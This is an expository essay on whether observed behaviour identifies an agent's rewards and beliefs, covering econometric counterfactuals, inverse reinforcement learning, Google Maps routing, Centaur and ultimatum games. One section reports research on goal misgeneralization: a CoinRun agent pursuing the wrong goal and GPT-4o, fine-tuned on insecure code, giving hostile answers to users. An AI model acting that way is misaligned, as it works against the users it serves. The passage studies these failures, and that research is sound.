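Someone who only wants to predict an agent needs a model of its goals and beliefs mainly when conditions change. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Rawat and Rust point out that the rate has varied too little for past records to show how buyers would respond to a cut, so economists estimated what Danish car owners want and used the estimates to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. But models that fit the records equally well may give different forecasts, and the records can't show which forecast is right.

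### Blocking the way to B

In the retirement example, the agent who likes the party gets 1 for going from A to B, while the agent who likes retirement gets −1 for going and 2 for each step in B. Both go 55% of the time. Suppose something blocks the way to B, so that going returns the agent to A. The worker still has the farewell party but must be back at work the next day.

Both actions now lead to A, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice. With a noise scale of 1, the log-odds of going are $r_{\text{go}} - r_{\text{stay}}$. This is 1 for the agent who likes the party, who goes $e/(1+e)$ of the time, or 73%, and −1 for the agent who likes retirement, who goes 27% of the time.

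The two agents choose differently because potential shaping depends on the transition probabilities. The second agent's reward for going includes an adjustment of −2, which cancels the value of the retirement that used to follow. Once the way is blocked, going no longer leads to retirement, but the adjustment remains.

Other reward functions give more extreme predictions. Every reward function that fits the original behaviour satisfies $r_{\text{go}} + r_B - 2r_{\text{stay}} = 1$. Since $r_B$ can be any number, so can $r_{\text{go}} - r_{\text{stay}}$. The agent might therefore go almost always or almost never after the change, and even unlimited observation of the original environment would not determine which.

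### Changes that every equivalent reward predicts alike

An agent's response to some changes is much safer to predict. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) derives a test for whether all the reward functions that fit an agent's past choices give the same prediction about a given change. The test covers almost any change to the rewards, actions, transition probabilities or discount factor. The table shows how often the agent would go after each of several changes, for the two retirement agents and for the log-policy reward, which fits any softmax agent.

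| Change | Likes the party | Likes retirement | Log-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Going earns 1 more | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Every reward doubles | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Only the reward for going doubles | 69% | 38% | 45% |
| Going leads back to A | 73% | 27% | 55% |
| The discount factor falls to 0 | 73% | 27% | 55% |

A bonus of 1 is safe because it adds the same amount to every candidate reward function. Two reward functions that differed only by shaping before the bonus still differ only by shaping afterwards. Economists have used this kind of change to study college tuition subsidies, payments for scrapping old cars, and bonuses for teachers in rural India that depended on how many classes they attended. The amount can vary with the state and the action, but the observer must be able to specify it without first estimating the agent's rewards.

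Doubling only the reward for going breaks that condition, because it adds 1 for the agent who likes the party and subtracts 1 for the one who dislikes it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that very few linear changes to the rewards are safe whatever the transition probabilities. The observer can add amounts fixed in advance, multiply every reward by the same number, or add a single quantity to all of them. Any other linear change is safe only if the transition probabilities have a special structure, which the observer has to check.

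Removing an action is also safe if the remaining actions keep their rewards and transition probabilities, because the shaping argument then applies to them as it did to the full set. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* gives the examples of withdrawing an option from an online platform and restricting a menu of treatments. An observer could use the log-policy reward to predict which of the remaining treatments a doctor would choose, and the prediction would be the same as with the doctor's true reward function. The observer could also calculate how much value the doctor would lose by switching to the policy for the restricted menu. Both calculations require the original transition probabilities and discount factor.

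Equivalent models therefore all make the same prediction if "go" is removed from the agent's options, but their predictions can differ completely if "go" stays and leads somewhere else. Predicting what the agent will do when an option is added is also risky, because its past choices don't show the level of the old rewards. The observer can't compare those rewards with the new option's reward, even if the new reward is known to be exactly 0. The prediction is safe only if the new option is a suitable mixture of old ones, in both its reward and where it leads.

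### Subsidies in dollars and in percentages

Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm that decides in each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, being active has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, and leaving yields a scrap value of 10. An economist can't work out all three numbers from the firm's choices and operating profits, so economists usually assume that one of them is zero. Setting the scrap value to zero gives an estimated entry cost of −0.5, as though someone paid the firm to enter. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead gives an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both sets of estimates fit the firm's behaviour perfectly.

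Now a government wants to encourage entry. It can pay 0.9 towards the entry cost, or it can pay 10% of the entry cost, which for this firm is the same thing. The table gives the probability that an inactive firm enters when demand is at its middle level:

| | True costs | Scrap value assumed zero | Fixed cost assumed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
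| Subsidy of 10% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |

The wrong assumptions don't make the predictions wrong if the subsidy is a fixed sum. With a percentage subsidy, the economist who assumed a scrap value of zero predicts that entry will fall, because the estimated entry cost is negative and a 10% subsidy on a negative cost acts as a tax. The economist who assumed a fixed cost of zero predicts that firms will enter and leave the market rapidly, because the estimated entry costs and scrap values are so large that firms can profit by collecting the subsidy when they enter and the scrap value when they leave.

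The same thing happened with real data on farmland in the United States, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the owners' costs in two ways. The first assumed, as earlier work had, that leaving land out of crops has no switching cost. The second used resale prices of land to avoid that assumption. Both sets of estimates predicted that a 10% rise in crop returns would expand cropland by roughly 6% in the long run (an elasticity of 0.57). But when the researchers raised the cost of replanting in the model by a tenth of the estimated benefit of leaving land fallow for a year, which resembles a tax on fertiliser, the first set predicted more cropland and the second predicted less. The second prediction is more plausible, though it depends on resale prices being a good measure of what land is worth to its owner.

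An observer who knows more about the rewards can sometimes predict how an agent will respond to a change in transition probabilities. In the simulated market, the economist knows how demand affects operating profits, and the firm cannot affect demand. The predicted response to a change in how demand fluctuates is therefore the same under all three sets of costs. Most applied studies that change the volatility of prices or demand are in the same position, so their forecasts may be sound if the assumed form of the rewards is right, even though forecasts of responses to changed transitions are generally unreliable.

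Predicting what an agent will do is also easier than predicting how much better or worse off it will be. Doubling every reward makes all three retirement agents go 69% of the time. Measured by the value of being in state A, the agent who likes the party gains 0.77, but an agent with the log-policy reward loses 0.83 because its rewards in A were already negative. By contrast, a fixed bonus of 1 for going makes each of them better off by 0.77.

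### Settling for a range

An observer who can't get a single prediction may still get a useful range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) finds the lowest and highest predictions given by any reward function that fits the data and satisfies some mild assumptions. In a market like the one above, the assumptions might be that entry costs and fixed costs are positive and that profits rise with demand.

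For the blocked path, suppose the observer knows that staying has a reward of 0 and that each step in B is worth between 0 and 2. The reward for going must then be between −1 and 1, so the agent will go between 27% and 73% of the time. This range is wide, but without the assumption the observer could not narrow the probability at all.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and their co-authors used the method to re-examine a 2007 study of three kinds of export subsidy. The study, which set several unknown costs to zero, found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising entry costs the lowest. This ranking holds under much weaker assumptions, but it still requires the amount a firm recovers on leaving the export market to be the same in all states. Without that assumption, entry subsidies could give the highest net return.

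### When the beliefs are unknown

In their forecasts, the economists assume that the agent knows how the changed environment works. Bellot and colleagues drop this assumption but give the observer more information about the agent's goals. Their observer sees how much utility each outcome yields, on a scale from 0 to 1, but doesn't know what the agent believes about causes and effects. Their focus is AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that maximises expected utility according to a causal model.

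An internal causal model consists of a rule for each variable, giving its value in terms of other variables and background factors the observer can't see. To work out what would happen if someone fixed a variable at a value, the agent replaces that variable's rule with that value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows each decision there. A grounded agent can still have any beliefs about what would happen if the environment changed, as long as they are consistent with those probabilities. The agent is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better in every internal model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

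Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its patients are of five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. Two types have blood pressure at one level, and the other three have it at a second level. Among patients at the first level, treatment 0 works for half and treatment 1 works for all. The system has learned these frequencies correctly. Now it has to treat patients who are also taking another drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at the first level.

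For the two types who were already at that level, nothing has changed. The observations contain no information about how the other three would respond, and the system could believe either of the following:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among the two types already at that level | 1 | 2 |
| Successes among the other three, first model | 0 | 2 |
| Successes among the other three, second model | 3 | 0 |
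| Overall success rate, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Overall success rate, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system with the first model will recommend treatment 1, and a system with the second will recommend treatment 0. Both models fit every observation made before the second drug arrived, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will recommend.

### Ruling out a decision

Whether an observer can rule out a decision depends on how much of the new situation was already present in the old one. Suppose someone fixes a variable at the value $z$, and let $c$ be the context, meaning whatever the agent can see about a case before it decides. Among the cases where the agent took decision $d$, let $m_d$ be the share in which the variable already had the value $z$ and the context was $c$, and let $u_d$ be the average utility in those cases. Let $n_d$ be the share in which the variable had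 some other value, so that nobody knows how those cases would turn out at $z$. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if there is another decision $d$ for which

$$\frac{u_d\, m_d}{m_d + n_d} \;>\; \frac{u_{d^*}\, m_{d^*} + n_{d^*}}{m_{d^*} + n_{d^*}}.$$

The left-hand side is the lowest expected utility that a grounded agent could assign to $d$, assuming that all the unknown cases would end up in context $c$ with a utility of 0. The right-hand side is the highest expected utility the agent could assign to $d^*$, assuming that all the unknown cases would end up in $c$ with a utility of 1. If the worst case for $d$ is better than the best case for $d^*$, the agent will not choose $d^*$. If no alternative $d$ passes this test, then for each alternative there are two internal models that fit the observations but give different rankings of $d$ and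 $d^*$.

The medical system sees nothing about a patient before it chooses, so both denominators equal 1. The worst case for treatment 1 is $1 \times 0.4 = 0.4$, and the best case for treatment 0 is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8$. Because 0.8 is greater than 0.4, the observer can't rule out treatment 0. By a similar calculation, the observer can't rule out treatment 1 either. If more than two thirds of the observed patients had already been at that blood pressure level, with the same success rates, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0 and known that the system would choose treatment 1.

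The test can be restated in terms of the preference gap, which is how much better the agent thinks one decision is than another. The observer can rule out the worse decision only if the lowest possible gap is above zero. Bellot and colleagues calculate lower bounds on the gap under several assumptions:

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0, at least | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1, at least |
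|---|---|---|
| The system's probabilities are exactly right | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| They are within 0.1 of the truth | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system has a goal of its own, which it meets in at least 90% of the cases where the observed measure shows success | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The drug is absent, but 90% of the new patients have blood pressure at that level | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure will behave differently, in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

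The last row holds for any data. If the agent knows that something about a variable has changed but nobody specifies what, the observer can never rule out any decision. The fourth row shows that even partial information about the new population helps a little.

Knowledge about causes narrows the range. In the medical example, the uncertainty exists because a hidden factor, the patient's type, could affect both blood pressure and the response to treatment. If the observer and the system both knew that there was no such factor, patients on the second drug would respond like those whose blood pressure was already at that level. Treatment 0 would work half the time and treatment 1 always, so the observer could predict the system's choice with certainty. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under a weaker assumption, that the hidden factor no longer matters once another observed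 variable is taken into account. An agent grounded in several environments is also easier to predict, since fewer internal models fit them all.

These bounds assume an observer with unlimited data who has seen what follows each decision, including those the agent seldom takes. The causal models also exclude feedback loops, so the bounds may be unreliable for a system whose variables affect each other.

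### What the agent thinks of its own decisions

The same approach can bound an agent's opinion of its own actions. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its medical system considers a treatment fair to women. By one common definition, the treatment is fair if the same women would have done equally well had they been men. Bellot and colleagues show that observation can't settle whether the system believes this. If the treatment works for 70% of women, the system could believe that the success rate for the same patients would have been anywhere from 0% to 100% had they been men. Whatever the rate for women, this range spans 100 percentage points and includes equal treatment. The hospital therefore can't show from observation that the system considers the treatment unfair, or even that it considers it nearly fair.

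Behaviour reveals somewhat more about harm. Here a decision harms a patient if the default decision would have worked and the chosen one doesn't. In the medical example before the second drug, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. A grounded system that gives treatment 1 instead of 0 must believe that this choice harms between 0% and 40% of patients. The figure is 0% if everyone who responds to treatment 0 also responds to treatment 1, and 40% if nobody responds to both.

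In general, the share is at least the default's success rate minus the chosen decision's, and at most the smaller of the default's success rate and the chosen decision's failure rate. The paper's formula uses the chosen decision's success rate where it should use the failure rate. It gives the same range in this case, but it also implies that choosing one treatment over another is certain to do harm when both always work.

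### Goals that separate after training

In the third row of the table of bounds, a system has learned a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced a simple case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

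No record of play from the training levels could have shown whether the agent would pursue the coin or run to the right. The result doesn't fully settle whether the agent wanted to go right or wanted the coin but had a strong habit of running to the right. Both descriptions are equally good for predicting where it will run next.

Something similar can happen in language models, where it is harder to list the candidate goals in advance. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw the user had not asked for. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. The original model did not give such answers. In a control experiment, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests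 so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become hostile.

The code alone is consistent with either a model that has learned to write insecure programs or one that has learned to act against its users. The difference in behaviour came from the requests, which suggests that the first version of the training taught something broader than a bad programming habit. But the model still answered most of the selected questions normally, so neither description would have predicted its behaviour well.

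## Acting on an agent's behalf with a model that predicts it

A driver takes the main road to work every morning. The trip takes 30 minutes, and a back road would take 22. One explanation is that the driver knows this but dislikes narrow lanes, and would give up 10 minutes to avoid them. Another is that the driver cares only about time and wrongly believes that the back road takes 32 minutes. Both models predict the main road every day, because under either one the driver weighs the back road as a 32-minute trip.

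The two models also predict the same response to many changes. Both predict that the driver will stay on the main road if roadworks add one minute and switch if they add five. An observer could forecast the response to any delay on the main road without knowing which model is right. The predictions differ if something corrects the driver's beliefs, such as a sign showing both travel times.

Now suppose a self-driving car chooses the route. It should take the main road if the driver dislikes narrow lanes, but if the driver is mistaken, it should take the back road and save 8 minutes. The car can copy the driver's choice without determining which model is right, but it will then repeat any mistake. To correct mistakes, it needs the right model, even though the roads haven't changed.

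### What each use requires

| Use of the model | What it has to get right | Will either model of the driver do? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting behaviour in familiar conditions | The policy | Yes |
| Forecasting behaviour after a change | How the policy responds to that change | Yes for delays on the main road, no for a sign showing travel times |
| Pursuing the agent's goals better than the agent does | The goals, separated from the agent's mistakes | No |

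In economics, Rawat and Rust similarly note that judging whether a tax leaves people better off requires knowing their preferences, even when past changes in the tax are enough to forecast their response. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same point about machine learning, noting that a system built to imitate someone can attribute false preferences to them as long as this helps it imitate them.

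### When the ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and Abate turn this into a test. Let $f(r)$ be the data that an agent with reward function $r$ would produce, and let $g(r)$ be whatever the observer wants to calculate from the reward function, such as the best plan for an assistant. Reward functions that produce the same data form a class whose members the observer can't tell apart. The ambiguity is harmless for the intended use if

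$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad g(r_1) = g(r_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. This is the definition of identifiability with the intended use as the quantity to identify. When it holds, the observer can pick any member of the class and still get the right answer. When it fails, no cleverer processing of the same data will help, because anything calculated from the data inherits the ambiguity.

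For a softmax agent, the ambiguity is harmless if the assistant acts in the same environment and with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that all the reward functions in a class then rank every possible policy in the same order. An assistant could therefore end either retirement agent's hesitation by sending it into retirement, without knowing whether the party or the retirement appealed to it. This improves on the agent's own behaviour if the hesitation is an error, but it may not if the hesitation reflects passing influences on the agent's reward that the observer can't see.

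If an agent always chooses the best plan, its choices generally don't show how it ranks the others, so an assistant that can't carry out the best plan might not know which one to use instead.

For a harmful case, Skalse and Abate imagine an agent stepping around a slippery grid. A step to the right lands on the square directly to the right, or on the square diagonally above or below it, with equal probability. Steps in other directions slip in the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for landing directly to the right and nothing for the diagonals. Another gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for each of the two diagonals. The expected reward for stepping right is the same:

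$$\frac{3 + 0 + 0}{3} = \frac{-3 + 3 + 3}{3} = 1.$$

The two agents behave identically when the signs are reversed for squares on the left. But a robot that never slips would earn 3 for each step to the right under one reward function and lose 3 under the other. Assistants often face different transition probabilities from the people they help, because people want help from something steadier or faster than they are.

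Even a small difference between the environments is enough to cause this problem. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that they rank all policies the same way, and a small distance guarantees a small loss from using one in place of the other. If the transition probabilities differ at all, every class contains reward functions whose distance from each other in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1.

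The same happens if the discount factor changes, which matters to an assistant that wants to correct someone's impatience. Suppose the person has a discount factor of 0.9 and the assistant uses 0.95. Add $0.9X$ to the person's reward for entering some state, and subtract $X$ from the reward for leaving it one step later. For the person the two changes cancel. For the assistant they add up to

$$0.9X - 0.95X = -0.05X,$$

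and since $X$ can be any number, they can reverse the assistant's choice.

These results are about the worst reward function in each class, and some of these functions contain huge rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate sketch a milder analysis, which assumes that the true reward function is probably simple and that the observer looks only for simple ones. Under these assumptions, ambiguity that causes serious problems in the worst case might rarely matter.

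### Routes on Google Maps

Route planning should suit this kind of inference, since millions of people choose between the same roads every day. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) treated road segments as states and turns as actions, and inferred a reward for each segment from travel time, distance, surface, road type and other features. The largest model also had a separate adjustment for every segment. Inferring rewards has a practical advantage over copying drivers, because the same reward function works for every destination, whereas a policy has to change with the destination.

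The model was tested on 10 million trips outside its training data, and a recommendation counted as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of car trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%. The inferred rewards raised it to 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16% over the hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and scooters, tested in nine metropolitan areas, the relative improvement was about 24%.

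This is good evidence that the model predicts routes and that drivers care about more than time, but weaker evidence that the recommendations serve drivers better. If the driver in the example is mistaken about the back road, recommending it would be an error. The trips also came from people using navigation, some of whom were presumably following a route that Google Maps had suggested. The system does correct one kind of mistake, because it recommends the route with the highest reward and ignores random deviations from it. But Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some learned rewards will not reflect what users truly want.

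One of their examples shows how a false reward can be useful. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This reward improved the recommendations by offsetting the map's error, even if drivers had no preference for gates. If someone later corrected the map but kept the reward, the model would recommend detours through the gate.

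### Centaur and the prediction of mistakes

Centaur predicts behaviour in a much wider range of tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) made it by further training Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. The experiments recorded more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers held back a tenth of the participants from training and measured the probability the model gave to these people's choices. The geometric mean was about 64% for Centaur, 57% for cognitive models designed for the particular tasks and 56% for the original Llama. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted well when the story in a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a choice between two options became a choice between three.

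In this test, the model is given all of a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why that can be misleading. Suppose one of two options is rewarded more often until, without warning, the odds reverse. A model that predicts people will repeat their last choice will be right on most trials, and wrong mainly when they switch. But if the model makes the choices itself, it tends to stay with the first option long after the odds have reversed.

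Namazova and colleagues therefore also let Centaur continue from its own choices. In the reversal task, it predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. A simple learning model had generated the choices it was predicting, so this result is weak evidence about people. A second task used human data. People explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not do so when it made its own choices. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur explored about as much as people in this task and earned a similar score (54.1 points against 52.8), but a model can match people on average without responding as they do to the number of choices left. On a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, Centaur made many more errors than people, often because it kept following a rule after the rule had changed.

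Acting in someone's place is harder for an assistant than predicting their choices one step at a time, because it no longer sees the person's own choices and so can't use them to correct its predictions after each step.

According to Live Science, a study published in January 2026 argued that Centaur had learned statistical shortcuts. The researchers, from Zhejiang University, removed crucial information from four tasks, and Centaur still generally predicted people's answers better than the specialised models. In one test, described by Neuroscience News, they replaced the question with an instruction to choose option A. A model that followed the instruction would choose A every time, so Centaur should have become worse at predicting the original answers. This matters for an assistant because people usually tell it that their goals have changed by giving it an instruction.

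Other critics object that Centaur explains nothing. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes the related point that successful prediction is not successful explanation. This objection matters little for a forecasting tool. As Namazova and colleagues point out, AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins without modelling how they fold. The objection matters more for an assistant, which, unlike a forecasting tool, has to identify which choices are mistakes.

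The spaceship task shows the difference. Each ship usually flies to one planet but sometimes goes to the other. If a rare flight ends in treasure, someone who plans ahead will take the other ship next time, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. Someone who repeats whatever led to treasure will take the same ship again. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) counts repeating the choice as a departure from the best strategy. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur reproduced both strategies and the mixtures of them seen in people. A forecaster should do this, but an assistant that acted on Centaur's predictions would repeat people's mistakes. Training rewarded Centaur equally for predicting mistakes and good choices, and the transcripts don't label which is which.

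### Acting while several models remain

The self-driving car has to choose a road even if it can't determine whether its driver is mistaken. For a driver who dislikes narrow lanes, the back road is worse than the best route by the equivalent of 2 minutes, while for a mistaken driver the main road is worse by 8.

The car could average over the models. If it gives the mistake a probability $q$, the back road has the lower expected loss when

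$$2(1 - q) < 8q,$$

so when $q$ is above 0.2. Averaging is convenient because the total reward of a plan is linear in the rewards, so the car can average the reward functions once and plan for the result. But the driver's choices can't supply $q$, because both models predict them equally well. The answer also depends on how extreme the models are. A dislike worth 60 minutes fits the record as well as one worth 10, and would raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.87. And if the car gave equal weight to a reward function and its exact opposite, they would cancel and every plan would look equally good.

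The car could instead guard against the worst case, but which road is safer depends on what it compares the outcome with. If it compares each road with the best possible route, the back road is safer, because it can lose at most 2 minutes and the main road can lose 8. Taking the main road at random on 20% of days makes the expected loss 1.6 minutes under either model. If the car looks only at how bad each trip could be in total, the main road is safer, because it is never worse than a 30-minute trip and the back road could be as bad as a 32-minute one.

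Barnes and colleagues describe a third comparison, on which they say that inverse reinforcement learning algorithms rest. Let $J(\pi, r)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$, and let $\pi_E$ be the observed policy. The algorithm looks for

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r}\; \left[ J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) \right].$$

This policy minimises the worst-case loss, across the possible reward functions, relative to what the person already does. Copying the person always gives a loss of zero, so the car will depart from the driver's habit only if another plan is better under every remaining model, and no such plan exists here.

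Staying near observed behaviour is thus a cautious rule. In familiar conditions, an assistant that follows it does no worse than the person would have done alone. But it also preserves the person's mistakes. A driver whose mistake wastes 8 minutes on one trip each working day would lose about 30 hours over 230 days.

| Rule | Route | Loss per trip if the driver dislikes narrow lanes | Loss per trip if the driver is mistaken |
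|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | Back road | 2 | 0 |
| Minimise the largest regret | Main road on 20% of days | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Minimise the largest total cost | Main road | 0 | 8 |
| Copy the driver | Main road | 0 | 8 |
| Ask a question that settles it | Whichever is right | Time spent asking | Time spent asking |

Any of these rules works better if the observer can first discard some of the models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining the behaviour of several imperfect people. The observer sets a limit on how far each person can fall short of the best plan, and keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding people can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues prove that it can come close to the set ideal behaviour would give, even if nobody behaves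 almost ideally, as long as the people's shortcomings vary enough to rule out the wrong rewards. They contrast this with likelihood methods, which tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often.

An incorrect limit can make the observer reject the correct model. If the observer assumes that the driver wastes at most 5 minutes, this rules out the model in which the driver is mistaken, because that model implies a waste of 8 minutes. If the driver really is mistaken, the observer has ruled out the correct explanation. A reward function that is indifferent between all outcomes also satisfies every limit, so Kim and colleagues still need another rule for choosing one reward function from the set.

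Asking the driver which route they want doesn't distinguish the two models, because the answer is the main road under both. The car has to ask how long the driver thinks the back road takes, or give the true times and then ask which route they want. If the two models are equally likely, the car's best choice without asking is the back road, with an expected loss of 1 minute. A question that settles which model is right is therefore worth at most 1 minute of the driver's attention if the car has to repeat it every morning, but up to 230 minutes if one answer is enough for the year.

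### Whose goals, if a mind has several?

The car's problem would be harder if the driver's dislike of the back road and expectation of delay were not separate. Kulveit, in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, proposes a model of the mind in which beliefs and motivations can hardly be separated. In this model, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and people act partly to make those predictions come true. Someone who strongly expects to fail may therefore act in ways that lead to failure. An observer who inferred goals from these actions would conclude that the person wanted to fail, but treating the expectation as only a mistaken belief would overlook that it helps cause the behaviour.

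Kulveit also thinks that a mind consists of many parts with their own aims, and asks which of them an assistant should align with. The assistant could go by what the person ends up approving, but then only the outcome of the parts' bargaining counts. It could ask the person questions, but carefully chosen questions can give one part more power than another, so the assistant might largely determine the answer. It could try to serve the whole system, including the way the parts settle their disagreements. But the balance between the parts may shift if the assistant extends the person's thinking and some parts grow faster than others. Or it could try to do what the person wants it to do, but then it has to work out what that is, and there may be no unique answer.

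Kulveit, who has no formal training in neuroscience, presents this as a best guess but expects the difficulty to remain even if the details are wrong. A commenter objected that predictive theories of the brain can describe goals perfectly well, and that beliefs and values are already hard to separate in standard expected utility theory. The commenter also thought that serving a collection of agents would not be too hard if the assistant found a fair way to divide the benefits among them.

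That objection weakens the case for this theory of the brain, but the practical difficulty remains. Kulveit points out that people are fairly consistent when they exchange stocks for money, yet many trade money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations. An assistant deciding whether to accept overtime on someone's behalf can predict each of these trades correctly and still not know which rate to use.

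## Agents that model one another

The driver on the main road has no reason to care what the car infers from the route chosen, but a buyer haggling over a price has reason to care what the seller infers, because the seller's next offer depends on it. An observer of the buyer therefore also has to work out what the buyer thinks the seller wants, expects and will do next.

Economists study such situations with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the pot as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about the money would accept any positive offer, but Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) report in *The nature of human altruism* that real responders are very likely to reject offers of less than 25% of the pot.

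Clifton considers two explanations for why a responder rejects low offers. The responder may dislike unfair treatment enough to give up money, or may expect to meet this proposer or an onlooker again and reject low offers now to get better ones later. The reputation explanation has an extra layer because it includes the responder's model of future proposers, who in turn have a model of the responder. Each layer adds models that might fit the same data, and with more than two agents the observer also has to consider what each agent thinks the others think of each other.

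### An offer that is too low

Clifton puts numbers on this. Let $s$ be the share offered to the responder, who regards anything below 0.4 as unfair. Let $F$ be how much the responder dislikes accepting an unfair offer, and $I$ how much they expect to gain in later games by rejecting one. Accepting an unfair offer is then worth $s - F$ and rejecting it is worth $I$, so the responder accepts when

$$s > F + I.$$

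The responder's choices depend only on the sum. This is another trade-off between beliefs and desires, because $I$ reflects what the responder believes about future games.

Suppose the proposer has two candidate models. In the fairness model, $F$ is 0.15 and $I$ is 0.05. In the reputation model, $F$ is 0.05 and $I$ is 0.15. $F + I$ is 0.2 in both, so under either model the responder rejects offers below 0.2 and accepts those above. Any record of past games is equally probable under both models, so a proposer who updates by Bayes' rule ends with the same probabilities they started with.

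Now the proposer meets this responder in a game that both know they will play only once. A reputation is worthless here, so $I$ drops out and the responder accepts any offer above $F$. An offer just above 0.15 succeeds under both models and leaves the proposer with about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 leaves the proposer with about 0.95, but succeeds only under the reputation model. If the proposer gives that model probability $\rho$, the lower offer looks better when

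$$0.95\,\rho > 0.85, \quad \text{so when} \quad \rho > \frac{0.85}{0.95} \approx 0.895.$$

Suppose the fairness model is true and $\rho$ is 0.9. The proposer expects 0.855 from the lower offer and 0.85 from the higher one, so they make the lower offer. The responder rejects it, and both get nothing. The proposer has risked the whole deal for an expected gain of 0.005. Earlier games, however many there were, would not have corrected this. The proposer can learn which model is true only from the rejection, which ends the game.

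Clifton acknowledges choosing the prior to produce this failure. With even odds on the two models, the proposer would offer 0.15 and get a deal. The example also leaves out all the other pairs that add up to 0.2. A proposer who thought every value of $F$ from 0 to 0.2 equally likely would expect an offer of $s$ in that range to succeed with probability $5s$ and earn $5s(1 - s)$ on average. This expected payoff rises until $s = 0.2$, so the proposer would offer 0.2. The earlier games already suggest that this offer is enough, and it would earn only 0.05 less than the best possible offer. This supports one of Clifton's recommendations, that agents be able to reason over a large class of models that fit the data.

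The example also assumes that the responder never makes mistakes, that $F$ is the same for every unfair offer, and that $F$ doesn't change when the responder expects no future games. Most importantly, it assumes that the responder had a reputation to consider in every earlier game. If the proposer had seen the responder answer an offer of 0.1 when no future games were expected, that answer alone would have distinguished the models.

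### Pretending to be tough

An agent may also want to hide its private characteristics, such as $F$, which game theorists call its type. In a pooling equilibrium, agents of different types all do best by taking the same action, so an observer learns nothing about their type from what they do.

Suppose a responder will play two games, and the second proposer will see what happened in the first. A tough responder has an $F$ of 0.15 and a soft one has an $F$ of 0. The first proposer offers 0.1, which a tough responder rejects. If a soft responder accepts, they reveal that they are soft, and the next offer will be close to zero. If they reject it, the second proposer still doesn't know which type they face. That proposer can offer just above 0.15 and be sure of keeping about 0.85, or offer almost nothing and keep nearly everything, but only a soft responder would accept the lower offer. The second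 proposer will make the higher offer if they think the responder has more than a 15% chance of being tough. The soft responder then rejects the first offer, because 0.15 later is better than 0.1 now.

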